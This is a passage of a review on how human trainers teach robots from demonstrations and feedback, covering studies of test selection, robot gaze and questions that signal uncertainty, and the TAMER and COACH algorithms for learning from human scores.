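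Song and colleagues sorted the errors into 11 kinds. For the model that classified workers by size, the group with the displays found an average of 20.3 images of each kind, compared with 6.4 for the other group. That group also found some rarer kinds of error that the group without the displays missed. The participants didn't retrain the models, so the study doesn't show that finding more errors improves them.

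A robot trainer may be able to watch only one rollout per round. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) studied this problem with a computer program as the teacher. The learner drove a simulated car on 40 short roads with obstacles such as stones, other cars and pedestrians. In each round, the teacher chose a road, watched the learner drive it once, estimated the learner's reward function and then gave a demonstration.

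To choose the road, the teacher considers many reward functions the learner might have and gives more weight to those that fit its past driving. For each road, it calculates how far off its current estimate of the learner could be in a nearly worst case. It then tests the road where that error is largest. To choose a demonstration, it looks for the highest value of

ratio = (probability that the expert would take these actions) / (probability that the learner would take them)

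Suppose a demonstration has two actions that the expert would certainly take. If the teacher estimates that the learner would take them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio is 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10. A high ratio means that the demonstration is natural for the expert and unlikely for the learner, so it probably teaches something new.

Zayanov and colleagues counted the rounds that the learner needed to come within a given distance of the best possible driving. The numbers are averages over 16 runs:

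| Teacher | Rounds to a loose target | Rounds to a strict target |
|---|---|---|
| Gives random demonstrations without watching | 16 | 96 |
| Watches a random road | 13 | 49 |
| Watches the road it chose | 8 | 46 |
| Knows the learner's policy exactly | 5 | 27 |

Choosing the test helped most at the beginning. For the strict target, it saved only three rounds compared with watching a random road, while watching and then choosing the demonstration saved far more.

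Another version of the teacher treated past rollouts as if the learner had never changed. It needed 102 rounds to reach the strict target, more than the teacher that watched nothing. The successful version gave older rollouts less weight when it chose the next test. Each counted 0.4 times as much as the one after it, so one from three rounds earlier counted only 0.064 times as much as the latest. Human trainers can make the same mistake as the unsuccessful version if they rely on a success they saw several demonstrations ago. They can't do these calculations in their heads, but software could do them and suggest the next test.

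### Measuring what the trainer believes

Efficiency is only an indirect measure of whether a trainer has understood the learner. *User Interface Interventions for Improving Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Phaijit, Sammut and Johal, 2023) proposes asking the trainer to predict, for a sample of cases, whether the robot would handle each one correctly. The robot then attempts them, and the share of correct predictions measures how well the trainer understands what the robot can do.

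The wrong predictions also indicate whether the trainer is more likely to leave gaps or to repeat demonstrations. Early in teaching, when the robot fails at almost everything, a trainer could be right most of the time by always predicting failure. Phaijit and colleagues therefore suggest the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of successes the trainer predicted, FP the number of failures they expected to be successes, and FN the number of successes they expected to be failures. In the sorting example, the trainer believes the robot can handle all nine cases when it can handle only three. The trainer's predictions therefore have an accuracy of 3/9, or 0.33, and an F1 score of 6/(6 + 6), or 0.5.

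Phaijit and colleagues tried the measure with 30 people who taught a virtual robot arm through a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. The robot had to sort objects into two bins by shape and colour. One group saw no extra information. Another saw the decision tree (a branching set of rules) the robot had learned. A third saw a label on each object showing whether the trainer had already demonstrated that combination of shape and colour, or only part of it.

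The trainers' predictions had an average F1 score of 0.77 with no extra information, 0.98 with the tree and 0.94 with the labels. People needed an average of 14.3 demonstrations without help, 8.7 with the tree and 9.0 with the labels. The tree and the labels didn't differ significantly on either measure.

The task had only nine combinations of shape and colour, and two objects of each. With help, people needed about one demonstration per combination. The displays may therefore have worked mainly by preventing repeats, and the study gives little evidence about whether they help when a robot has to generalise to many untried cases. Phaijit and colleagues also suggest having a virtual robot act out test cases in the headset, which would save the time a real arm needs, but they didn't test this.

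Asking people to predict behaviour can also improve their understanding. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) reversed the usual roles by having 206 people learn how an agent behaved in two simple games. One group only watched demonstrations. A second also predicted the agent's path in some cases and saw the correct answer after a mistake. A third did the same, but after a mistake they also received an extra demonstration and then more tests until they got the point right. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups.

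Afterwards, everyone predicted the agent's path in new cases, and Lee and colleagues scored each prediction by how much less reward it earned than the best path. The average loss was 0.42 for people who had only watched and 0.24 for those who received the full programme, a reduction of 43%. The group with tests and corrections alone averaged 0.29, which didn't differ significantly from either. People's ratings of their own understanding didn't differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.41), so asking trainers whether they understand a robot is a poor substitute for asking them to predict what it will do. However, the agent's policy was fixed, and a trainer has to keep up with one that changes.

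### Whether trainers keep the skill

If trainers learned what makes a good demonstration, they might need less guidance later. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, Aoyama and Howard (2021) tested this with 32 people who taught two movements to a simulated pendulum. For each movement, participants chose two moments to demonstrate, each defined by the pendulum's angle and speed. During a single round on the first movement, one group received a score out of 100 for its choices and could adjust them as often as it liked. The control group never saw a score.

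The score measured how different the two moments were. In the paper's model, each moment is an arrow, and the score is 100 times the sine of the angle between the arrows, so an angle of 30 degrees scores 50 and a right angle scores 100. Participants saw only this number, so they learned about the quality of their demonstrations but nothing about the pendulum's behaviour.

While the score was available, the guided group improved by 39 points and the control group fell by 4 (p = 0.009). The pendulum's error also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.062). After the score was removed, the guided group taught the first movement only 3 points better than at the start, with no significant difference from the control group. The guided group taught the second movement 35 points better, while the control group taught it 1 point worse (p = 0.029).

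Aoyama and Howard interpret this as little retention on the same movement but real transfer to the other. This combination is puzzling because the score doesn't depend on the movement, so anyone who had learned to choose two very different moments should have done better on both. With so few participants, one of the two results could easily be a fluke, and the study gives no firm evidence that the skill lasts.

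People can also improve without advice if they see the updated model after every example, but this depends on how the model learns. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021), 800 online participants taught a program where the borders lay between coloured regions on 12 maps. They could click eight points per map, and after each click they saw the program's new borders and its accuracy.

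Half the participants taught a nearest-neighbour model, which gives every point the colour of the closest example. The others taught a decision tree, which divides the map with a series of rules. Participants did better than random clicking with both models. Their advantage grew over the 12 maps with the nearest-neighbour model, but it did not clearly grow with the tree when their earlier clicks stayed on screen.

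Keeping those clicks on screen raised scores for both models. With the nearest-neighbour model, people who could see their clicks beat random choice from the second map onwards, while those who couldn't did so only from the seventh. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that seeing the clicks was especially useful with this model because it consists of them, whereas clicks relate less directly to a tree's rules. Everyone saw the updated borders, so the study doesn't measure how much the borders helped.

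### A procedure for the trainer

These studies support a procedure for a trainer who can watch only some of what a robot has learned.

1. Define the test grid before teaching. It should include everything that will vary when the robot is in use. For the plant tray, that is 100 positions. For the sorting robot, it is every shape in front of every bin, with several colours of block if the colours will vary. The grid can't reveal a failure in a case that it leaves out.

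2. Choose a few tests that span the grid, such as the corners and the centre, and predict the result before each rollout. Replay a demonstration only to check for slips. When the robot passes all the tests, switch to new ones, and repeat some old tests from time to time because later teaching can change what the robot does there.

3. Show failures as well as successes. If a reliable simulation is available, run the whole grid and mark both on a map, as in the maze. Otherwise, keep a record of each tested case and when the robot last attempted it.

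4. Demonstrate at the edge of what works, close to a success and on the side with the most failures. The evidence for this step is weak, since the rules in the maze experiment didn't significantly improve on the map alone.

5. Decide in advance when to stop. With a simulation, the trainer can stop when the robot succeeds on 90% of the grid. With a real robot and a tray of 100 plants, they can test 23 different plants chosen at random and stop if all 23 succeed. A robot that fails on 11 or more plants has less than a 5% chance of passing. At 25 seconds each, the tests take just under ten minutes. If the robot fails one, the trainer should teach it further and draw a new sample, but each extra attempt gives a poor robot another chance to pass by luck.

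## Showing predictions and uncertainty while teaching continues

Test rollouts interrupt a lesson because the trainer has to stop demonstrating and watch. The learner could instead show what it has learned during the demonstrations. For example, when a trainer picks up a block, a sorting robot can predict which bin the block will go in and look at that bin before the trainer puts the block down. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a robot can do this for every object in a lesson. The trainer still decides what to teach, sees each wrong prediction just before correcting it, and can stop once the predictions are correct.

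### How the learner makes and signals a prediction

Huang and colleagues' learner has a belief, which assigns a probability to each of many possible reward functions. Each function is a set of weights, written θ, on features such as the distance from an object to a bin or whether their shapes match. In the paper's online study, the learner considered 1,024 sets of weights.

When the trainer selects an object, the learner calculates how likely a trainer with each set of weights would be to choose each bin:

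p(a | θ) ∝ exp(βQ)

Here a is the action of putting the object in a particular bin, Q is the total reward that this action leads to under θ, and β is how reliably the trainer picks the better action. With two bins, a trainer picks the better one with probability 0.95 if its βQ is 2.94 higher. (That is the natural logarithm of 19, and 0.95 is 19 times 0.05.)

The learner then averages these probabilities over its belief b:

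P(a) = Σ b(θ) × p(a | θ)

The robot signals the bin with the highest P(a) by moving towards it or looking at it. Its speed is its maximum speed multiplied by P(a), so a slow movement means low confidence. Once the trainer has placed the object, the learner updates its belief:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × p(a | θ)

Weights that made the trainer's choice likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

Suppose a trainer sorts by shape into two bins, and the learner considers only two rules. It gives "nearest bin" a probability of 0.8 and "same shape" 0.2. Under each rule, there is a 0.95 probability that the trainer chooses the bin the rule predicts and a 0.05 probability that the trainer chooses the other.

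| | Block on which the rules disagree | Block on which the rules agree |
|---|---|---|
| Bin the robot signals | The nearest (wrong) | The one both rules choose (right) |
| Probability of that bin | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Speed of the signal | 77% of maximum | 95% of maximum |
| Belief in "same shape" afterwards | 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) = 0.83 | 0.20, as before |

On the next block where the rules disagree, the robot signals the bin with the matching shape, with a probability of 0.79. The signal changes direction, but its speed rises only from 77% to 79% of the maximum. A second demonstration of this kind raises the belief in "same shape" to 0.99 and the speed to 94%.

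When the rules agree on a block, the robot learns nothing from the trainer's choice, because that choice was equally likely under both rules. The trainer also learns little, because the robot's predictions for these blocks are quick and correct even though it favours the wrong rule.

### When seeing predictions improves teaching

Huang and colleagues first simulated ideal trainers who knew how the learner updated its belief but could be wrong about its starting belief or which features it had. Seeing the learner's predictions improved teaching only when the learner had started with a biased belief. In the other cases the learner could not learn the task, but seeing predictions still helped trainers estimate its performance, which they otherwise overestimated.

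The researchers then recruited 87 people online to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants clicked on an object and the program moved it to the correct bin, so every demonstration was correct, but some objects were more useful to demonstrate than others. When feedback was on, the learner's avatar first moved to the bin it predicted and announced its guess.

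To measure how well trainers understood the learner, Huang and colleagues used the gap between its estimated and true performance:

gap = trainer's estimate − learner's performance

The estimate is a rating of how well the learner has learned a rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Performance is the average probability that the learner gives to the correct bin. The gap is the estimate minus performance, so it is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. For example, an estimate of 0.8 for a learner that scores 0.5 gives a gap of +0.3.

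The gap is easy to collect, but it has two weaknesses. A rating isn't a probability, so two people who give the same rating may expect different success rates. The gap can also be zero when the trainer is wrong about which cases the learner can handle. If the sorting robot handles three of nine cases and the trainer expects it to handle three others, the gap is zero because the totals match. The F1 score that Phaijit and colleagues proposed compares predictions with results case by case, so it is also zero, which is its worst possible value.

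The effect of feedback depended on how the learner started:

| Learner's starting point | Learner's performance with feedback | Gap with feedback | Change in teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference between rules | No difference | Smaller for both rules | None reported |
| Strong bias towards the closest bin | Better | No significant change reported | More outer-ring objects |
| No shape feature | Worse | Smaller for the shape rule | More outer-ring objects and longer lessons |

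Feedback made trainers more confident that the unbiased learner had learned both rules, which it was capable of learning. Their estimates improved, but there was little left to fix. The biased learner kept predicting the closest bin for outer-ring objects, and trainers responded by giving it more examples from that ring.

All participants taught first without feedback and then with it. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had seen the predictions would have carried what they learned about the robot into the condition without feedback. Participants had completed a practice task beforehand. Some of the gain with the biased learner could still come from experience, but experience alone doesn't easily explain why performance improved with one learner and fell with another.

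Showing the learner's confidence through the avatar's speed did not significantly affect how well people taught the biased learner. When the avatar always moved at the same speed, people tended to overestimate how well it had learned the shape rule, but they found it easier to know when to stop, perhaps because a constant speed was simpler to interpret.

### A learner that cannot represent the task

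Some learners can't master a task however well people teach them. The learner without a shape feature, for example, couldn't represent "same shape", so no demonstration could teach it that rule. Feedback led trainers to persist longer with the outer ring before they recognised the problem. These trainers then judged the learner's limits more accurately, but were less willing to teach it again.

The learner's performance also fell, probably because fitting the extra outer-ring examples with the features it had made it less accurate on the inner ring. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation. A trainer who can see the failure but doesn't know its cause may make the learner worse by giving it more examples.

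Repeated predictions can help a trainer tell a missing feature from a strong bias. In the two-bin example, each demonstration that contradicts "nearest bin" multiplies the odds of "same shape" by 19. If the robot still signals the nearest bin after three such demonstrations, either it started with odds of more than 6,859 to 1 in favour of that rule, or it has no shape rule. A trainer who sees the same mistake after several clear corrections should therefore stop demonstrating and find out which features the learner has.

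The pattern is less clear when the learner has other features, because it may replace one wrong rule with another. Huang and colleagues' most sophisticated simulated trainer could identify the missing feature by comparing the learner's predictions with those of possible learners that each lacked a different feature. This works only if the trainer's list of possible learners includes the actual learner.

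### Gaze and other cues from robots

Predictions are easy to follow when an avatar announces them. Huang and colleagues repeated the task with a PR2, a research robot that could signal only by turning its head. They used the biased learner and recruited 17 students, who again taught without feedback first and weren't told what the robot's gaze meant.

Nine of the 17 realised that the gaze was related to the PR2's model of the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or acknowledging the demonstration. When it looked down at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the gaze varied.

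With gaze, the nine trainers who understood it demonstrated more outer-ring objects (p < 0.02), and their robots learned better (p = 0.01). These trainers' estimates improved only for the inner-ring rule. The eight who misunderstood the gaze had the same practice but showed none of these effects, so practice is a less likely explanation for the gain. But the groups are small, and the trainers who understood the gaze may simply have been more attentive.

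The eight trainers also found it easier to tell when to stop (p = 0.036) and what the robot knew (p = 0.049) once it used gaze. Their robots' performance did not justify that impression. A signal that people misread can therefore make them feel that they understand a learner better when they do not.

Earlier experiments tested cues that reveal uncertainty rather than a single prediction. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) argued that learners should be designed around how ordinary people teach and should show the teacher their state. She tested this in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game from her work with Cynthia Breazeal in which players teach a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Players could score Sophie's actions or guide the robot by pointing out an object to use next.

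In one version, Sophie looked for a second at the object involved in each action that she rated about equally good. The more options she was considering, the more she looked around before acting. Thomaz compared when players gave guidance with and without this behaviour:

| Actions Sophie was considering | Share of guidance with gaze | Share of guidance without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 79% | 85% |
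| Three or more | 48% | 36% |

Moments with exactly three options count in both rows, so the columns add up to more than 100%. With gaze, players gave 21% of their guidance when Sophie had more than three options, compared with 15% without gaze. The change was in the right direction but modest. Thomaz used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and found p-values of 0.015 for the first row and 0.027 for the second. Two-sided tests would double these values, putting the second just above the usual limit of 0.05.

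Gaze also gave players more time to offer guidance. Each look lasted a second, so Sophie waited longest when she had the most options, whereas her wait was constant in the other version. Players may have given more guidance at those moments because they had longer to respond. A version in which Sophie waited as long without looking at anything would separate the effect of gaze from the effect of extra time. The comparison also measured only when players gave guidance, so it doesn't establish that Sophie learned faster with gaze.

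Thomaz's thesis also reports a study with Leonardo, an expressive robot. People taught it the names of three buttons, then asked it to switch them on. For nine people, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and shrugged when it was confused. For nine others, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point at a button. People who saw the cues asked it to point to a button 1.4 times on average to check what it had learned, compared with 6.9 times for the others (p = 0.015). People who wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo staring at the red one sometimes named the red one instead.

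The cues helped in sessions with at least two errors, where naming the buttons took an average of 65 seconds with them and 250 without (p = 0.003). In sessions with no more than one error, naming took longer with the cues (41 seconds, compared with 25 without) because people waited for the robot's gaze before moving on. These comparisons are rough, since the cues may also have affected how many errors occurred, but they suggest that such cues can slow down a lesson that is going well.

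### Questions that reveal uncertainty

A learner can also reveal its uncertainty by asking questions. Simon, a humanoid robot at Georgia Tech, learned to recognise figures made of two paper shapes, such as a house with a triangle on top of a square. It kept every rule that fitted the examples so far and asked about a figure on which those rules were evenly split. If eight rules remain and the figure is a house under four of them, either answer eliminates four. Two more questions that split the rules evenly leave only one rule. A trainer who understands the questions can see where the remaining rules give different answers.

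*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes a pilot study in which the robot Simon couldn't speak. To request a different piece, Simon pointed at the one to replace, looked at a group of shapes and lit its ears in the requested colour. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures didn't recognise them as questions, and some thought red ears meant Simon was angry.

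These five did understand that Simon's shrug meant it was unsure of an answer, but they couldn't tell from the shrug which examples would help. Nearly 30% of their examples gave Simon no new information, compared with 16% for two people whose robot gave neither signal. Their lessons also took longer. With nine participants, none of these differences is statistically reliable, but Chao and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous gestures discouraged people from working through the shapes systematically.

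Both participants who understood the questions wanted a more active part in the teaching. One answered them all and taught four figures perfectly, but when Simon stopped asking, this participant became sceptical and added tests and examples of his own. The other thought that Simon's questions were inefficient and wanted to disobey them. The two people whose robot asked nothing wanted Simon to ask questions, or wanted to be able to ask it what it didn't understand.

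Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, ran a follow-up study with 24 people and a version of Simon that could speak. Each person taught Simon under four conditions: it asked nothing, asked after every example, asked only when it was no longer learning much from the trainer's examples, or asked only when the trainer invited questions.

Without questions, only six of the 24 trainers taught the figure exactly, and people overestimated what Simon had learned. All three kinds of questioning improved Simon's accuracy, with no significant difference between them. They also made trainers' estimates more accurate, though people now underestimated Simon and kept teaching after it had finished learning, so the lessons were no shorter. Practice and differences between the figures may have contributed to these results, because everyone taught without questions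 first and each way of teaching was always paired with the same figure.

People felt least in control when Simon asked a question after every example. One person found this easy because it required no thought, which is a drawback if the trainer is supposed to notice what the questions miss. Asked to choose, two-thirds preferred a robot that waited for an invitation to ask over one that decided when to ask. Trainers also declined many questions that Simon could already answer. Simon asked these because it could request a change to only one piece at a time and sometimes needed an intermediate figure.

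Inviting the learner to ask questions can also help the trainer know when to stop. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) divided the work between a person and a virtual learner. Each figure had six features, three of which determined whether it was a house. After one example of a house, 64 rules are possible, because each feature may or may not matter. The trainer then shows another house with all three irrelevant features changed, which leaves eight rules. The learner can't narrow the rules this way efficiently on its own, because if it changed three features at once and the result wasn't a house, it wouldn't know which of them mattered.

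The learner's questions then reduce the rules to four, two and one. All ten people using this procedure taught the figure exactly, because they kept pressing an "Any questions?" button until the learner had none left. Stopping there is safe only if the answers were correct and the learner can represent the right rule, since a learner without the necessary feature can also run out of questions.

The learner can ask about more than single examples. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* distinguishes requests for a label, requests for a demonstration and questions about a feature, such as whether colour matters. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of participants in that research rated feature questions the smartest. Participants were judging how the robot came across, but feature questions also tell the trainer more directly what kind of thing the learner is unsure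 about.

The robot has to work out which feature the trainer has neglected before it can ask about it. Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. Centimetres from a laptop and degrees of tilt can't be compared directly, so they simulate how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when they don't, then compare the real demonstrations with both. A language model also judges which features are relevant to the task, which makes the robot less likely to ask about irrelevant ones.

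### Choosing a signal and checking that trainers understand it

A robot can show its prediction with a glance or movement when the task has a few options that are far apart, such as bins on a table. If there are many options or several steps, it should name its prediction or display it on a screen. A phrase such as "probably the left bin" or a percentage shows confidence more clearly than speed does. If the trainer needs to know which examples to give, the robot should ask a specific question rather than shrug. If trainers want to stay in charge, the robot can signal that it has a question and wait until they ask to hear it.

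The designer must also consider how the signal changes the trainer's behaviour. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) proposes a method for robots that share control of a movement with a person. When the robot displays its belief, its learning algorithm accounts for the person having seen it. For example, someone who sees that the robot has identified the right goal may stop steering. An algorithm that ignored the display could wrongly infer that the person does not want that goal.

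Trainers need an explanation of the signal before they start. For the sorting robot, the explanation could be: "When you pick up a block, the robot looks at the bin where it expects you to put the block. It does this even when it is wrong." The second sentence matters because some students mistook the PR2's gaze for a nod. Huang and colleagues suggest explaining the gaze to participants but didn't test whether doing so helps.

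The designer can then run a short check of whether trainers understand the signals. The designer should first show them a signal and ask what it meant, without offering any answers, because asking "Which bin does the robot expect?" would reveal that the signal predicts a bin. Trainers can then identify the predicted bin in several examples. With three bins, the chance of guessing four in a row correctly is about 1%. If the robot also signals confidence, trainers should compare two signals and choose the less certain one.

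People can understand the signal without understanding the learner, so they should also predict what the learner will do in new cases without any signal. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) describes a test of this kind. Participants taught a robot to move around a grid, predicted its next action from five random positions and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. They also predicted which goal it would reach, if any. Wrong predictions made with high certainty matter most, because the trainer has no reason to test those cases.

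## Interpreting feedback from a trainer who watches the learner

Trainers who know how a learner usually behaves tend to judge its next action against that behaviour. They may praise a clumsy attempt when the learner has just begun, then punish the same attempt a week later. Their scores therefore depend on the learner's current policy as well as the action. Many algorithms treat each score as a fixed rating of the action, and they can go wrong when the trainer's standard changes.

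### Three dogs and the same step

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three. After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward), with zero labelled "Do Nothing".

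Each dog made three runs. In the first two it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route whatever feedback it had received. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the scores for the first step of that run:

| Dog's first two runs | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog seemed to improve | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright, so it stayed the same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
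| Good, so it seemed to get worse | −10.8 | −18 |

Scores for the improving dog differed from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), which didn't differ significantly from each other. The evidence that the improving dog earned real praise is weaker, because its scores were above zero on a one-sided test (p < 0.05), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The paper doesn't state how many people took part.

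Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but those trainers may have been tired. Fatigue can't explain the result of the dog experiment, because all three groups had watched two runs when they scored the step. The labels may explain part of the effect, since a participant who had read that the dog was "bad" already expected little of it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, likewise argue that how people use reward and punishment depends on what they expect of the learner.

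### Scores as advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a trainer's score approximates a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions available in that situation, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

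Suppose a robot can take three routes, worth 2, 5 and 8, and nearly always takes the same one. The policy's average value is then close to the value of that route. If the robot tries the route worth 5, its advantage depends on its habit:

| Route the robot usually takes | Policy's average value | Score for the route worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The worst | 2 | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| The middle one | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
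| The best | 8 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

Under this model, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it, because adopting it raises the average against which the trainer judges it. Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback this way. They reward a rough version of a behaviour while it is an improvement, reward it less as it becomes routine, and stop accepting it once the animal can do better.

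The dog experiment fits the model only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave the steady dog clearly negative scores (p < 0.01). The dog that got worse should have received the lowest scores but didn't. Participants may have expected a dog in training to improve and marked it down when it didn't. The results are stronger evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that it follows this formula.

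### TAMER

Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) divide the method into three parts. One assigns each score to the recent actions it probably refers to, since people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. Another fits a function, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the score the trainer would give to action a in situation s. The last chooses the action with the highest predicted score. After a score h, the learner adjusts the function's weights w:

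new w = w + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × ∇Ĥ(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate and ∇Ĥ is how much the prediction changes with each weight. If the learner stores one number per action, the update moves that number a fraction α of the way towards the latest score.

TAMER considers only the next score because it assumes the trainer has already taken later consequences into account. This avoids a problem with learners that maximise total praise over time. If each step towards a goal earns +1 and each step back earns nothing, such a learner can earn unlimited praise by stepping back and forth without ever reaching the goal. People don't seem to intend praise as something to accumulate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* found in two virtual animal-training experiments that a model treating feedback as comments on actions fitted better than one treating it as reward to be maximised.

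A moving standard still causes problems for TAMER. Suppose the robot usually takes the worst route, then tries the route worth 5 and receives +3. It next tries the best route, worth 8, receives +6 and keeps taking it. Once the trainer regards that route as normal, its advantage is zero. After two scores of zero, its average score is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, which is lower than the +3 for the route worth 5. A learner that fits all its scores equally will now switch to the route worth 5, and will return to the best route only after the trainer punishes the switch.

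Some versions of TAMER avoid part of this problem by not learning while the trainer is silent. Weak praise can still be harmful, because a score of +1 lowers any estimate above 1.

Fitting a function to scores can still work well. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), all nine agents matched or beat their trainers at the Atari game Bowling after only 15 minutes of training.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose standard moves with the learner. It doesn't predict scores. It treats each score f as an advantage and uses it to adjust the policy's parameters θ:

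change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability with which the policy chose the action, and ∇π is the direction in which changes to θ raise that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner taking some actions, and so receiving scores for them, more often than others. Praise makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing. When praise for the route worth 8 fades to zero, the robot therefore keeps taking it.

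If the scores match the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A trainer would need to see the policy itself to give exact advantages, but real trainers must estimate the policy from the learner's actions.

A trainer can misjudge the learner's general level without much harm, provided they apply the same standard to every action in a situation, because adding the same amount to every action's score leaves the average update unchanged. For example, a trainer who hasn't noticed the robot's progress may still judge it against an average of 2, and so give +3 to the route worth 5 and +6 to the route worth 8. COACH will still come to favour the better route over many trials. But if the trainer praises the route worth 5 and overlooks the other, the robot will learn to prefer the worse one.

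Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predict that COACH makes established habits hard to correct. In a common type of policy, which converts a preference for each action into a probability, feedback changes the preference for the chosen action in proportion to 1 − π(s, a), where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing that action. Punishing an action that the learner takes 99% of the time then has one-fiftieth of the effect of punishing one that it takes half the time. They didn't test this prediction.

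### Comparing the algorithms

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward over time. The learner had to cross a simulated grid of 40 cells while avoiding six of them. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
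| Reward for reaching the goal, penalty for the six cells | Learned well | Sometimes failed | Did poorly |
| The same, plus praise for each correct step | Did poorly because it looped to collect praise | Did best | Did nearly as well |
| Advantage over the current policy | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts at the task | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

COACH did poorly with the first kind of feedback because each score affected only the latest action. Once the researchers let scores affect earlier actions too, it learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. With the third kind, TAMER's median result caught up after about ten attempts, but some runs never recovered.

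Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The third kind gave COACH a larger advantage than a real trainer's feedback would, because the program calculated it from the learner's exact policy. According to the paper, the simplified TAMER in this comparison added α times each score to its estimate, whereas standard TAMER moves the estimate towards the score. The 29% failure rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often standard TAMER would fail.

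The researchers then taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer used a game controller to give scores of +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned each of the five in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. In one of those two, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded the whole sequence.

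They also built a case in which praising a behaviour made TAMER abandon it. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. This can happen when a reward is lower than the current estimate. With invented estimates of 6 for staying and 5.5 for moving, and an α of 0.2, a reward of 1 lowers the estimate for staying to 6 + 0.2 × (1 − 6) = 5, which is below the estimate for moving.

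These tests show that the problem can occur on a real robot, but not how often ordinary trainers would cause it. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback that suits COACH.

### Displays that change the feedback

What a learner displays can also change how much feedback people give, just as Sophie's gaze affected when players offered guidance. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested two displays with 51 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris online. Participants could train as often as they liked for seven days. Sixteen saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the other 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move.

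The uncertainty measure was a crude weighted distance between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. Even a wrong score made the agent appear more certain about similar boards.

| Display | Training time | Amount of feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 926.5 |
| Performance | 220% more | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
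| Uncertainty | 128% more | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased the amount of feedback (p = 0.034 for performance and p = 0.016 for uncertainty, on one-sided tests). Neither had a statistically significant effect on the agents' final performance (p = 0.267 and p = 0.24). Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the performance display improved the agents and the uncertainty display made them worse. The averages differ in those directions, but differences this large could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

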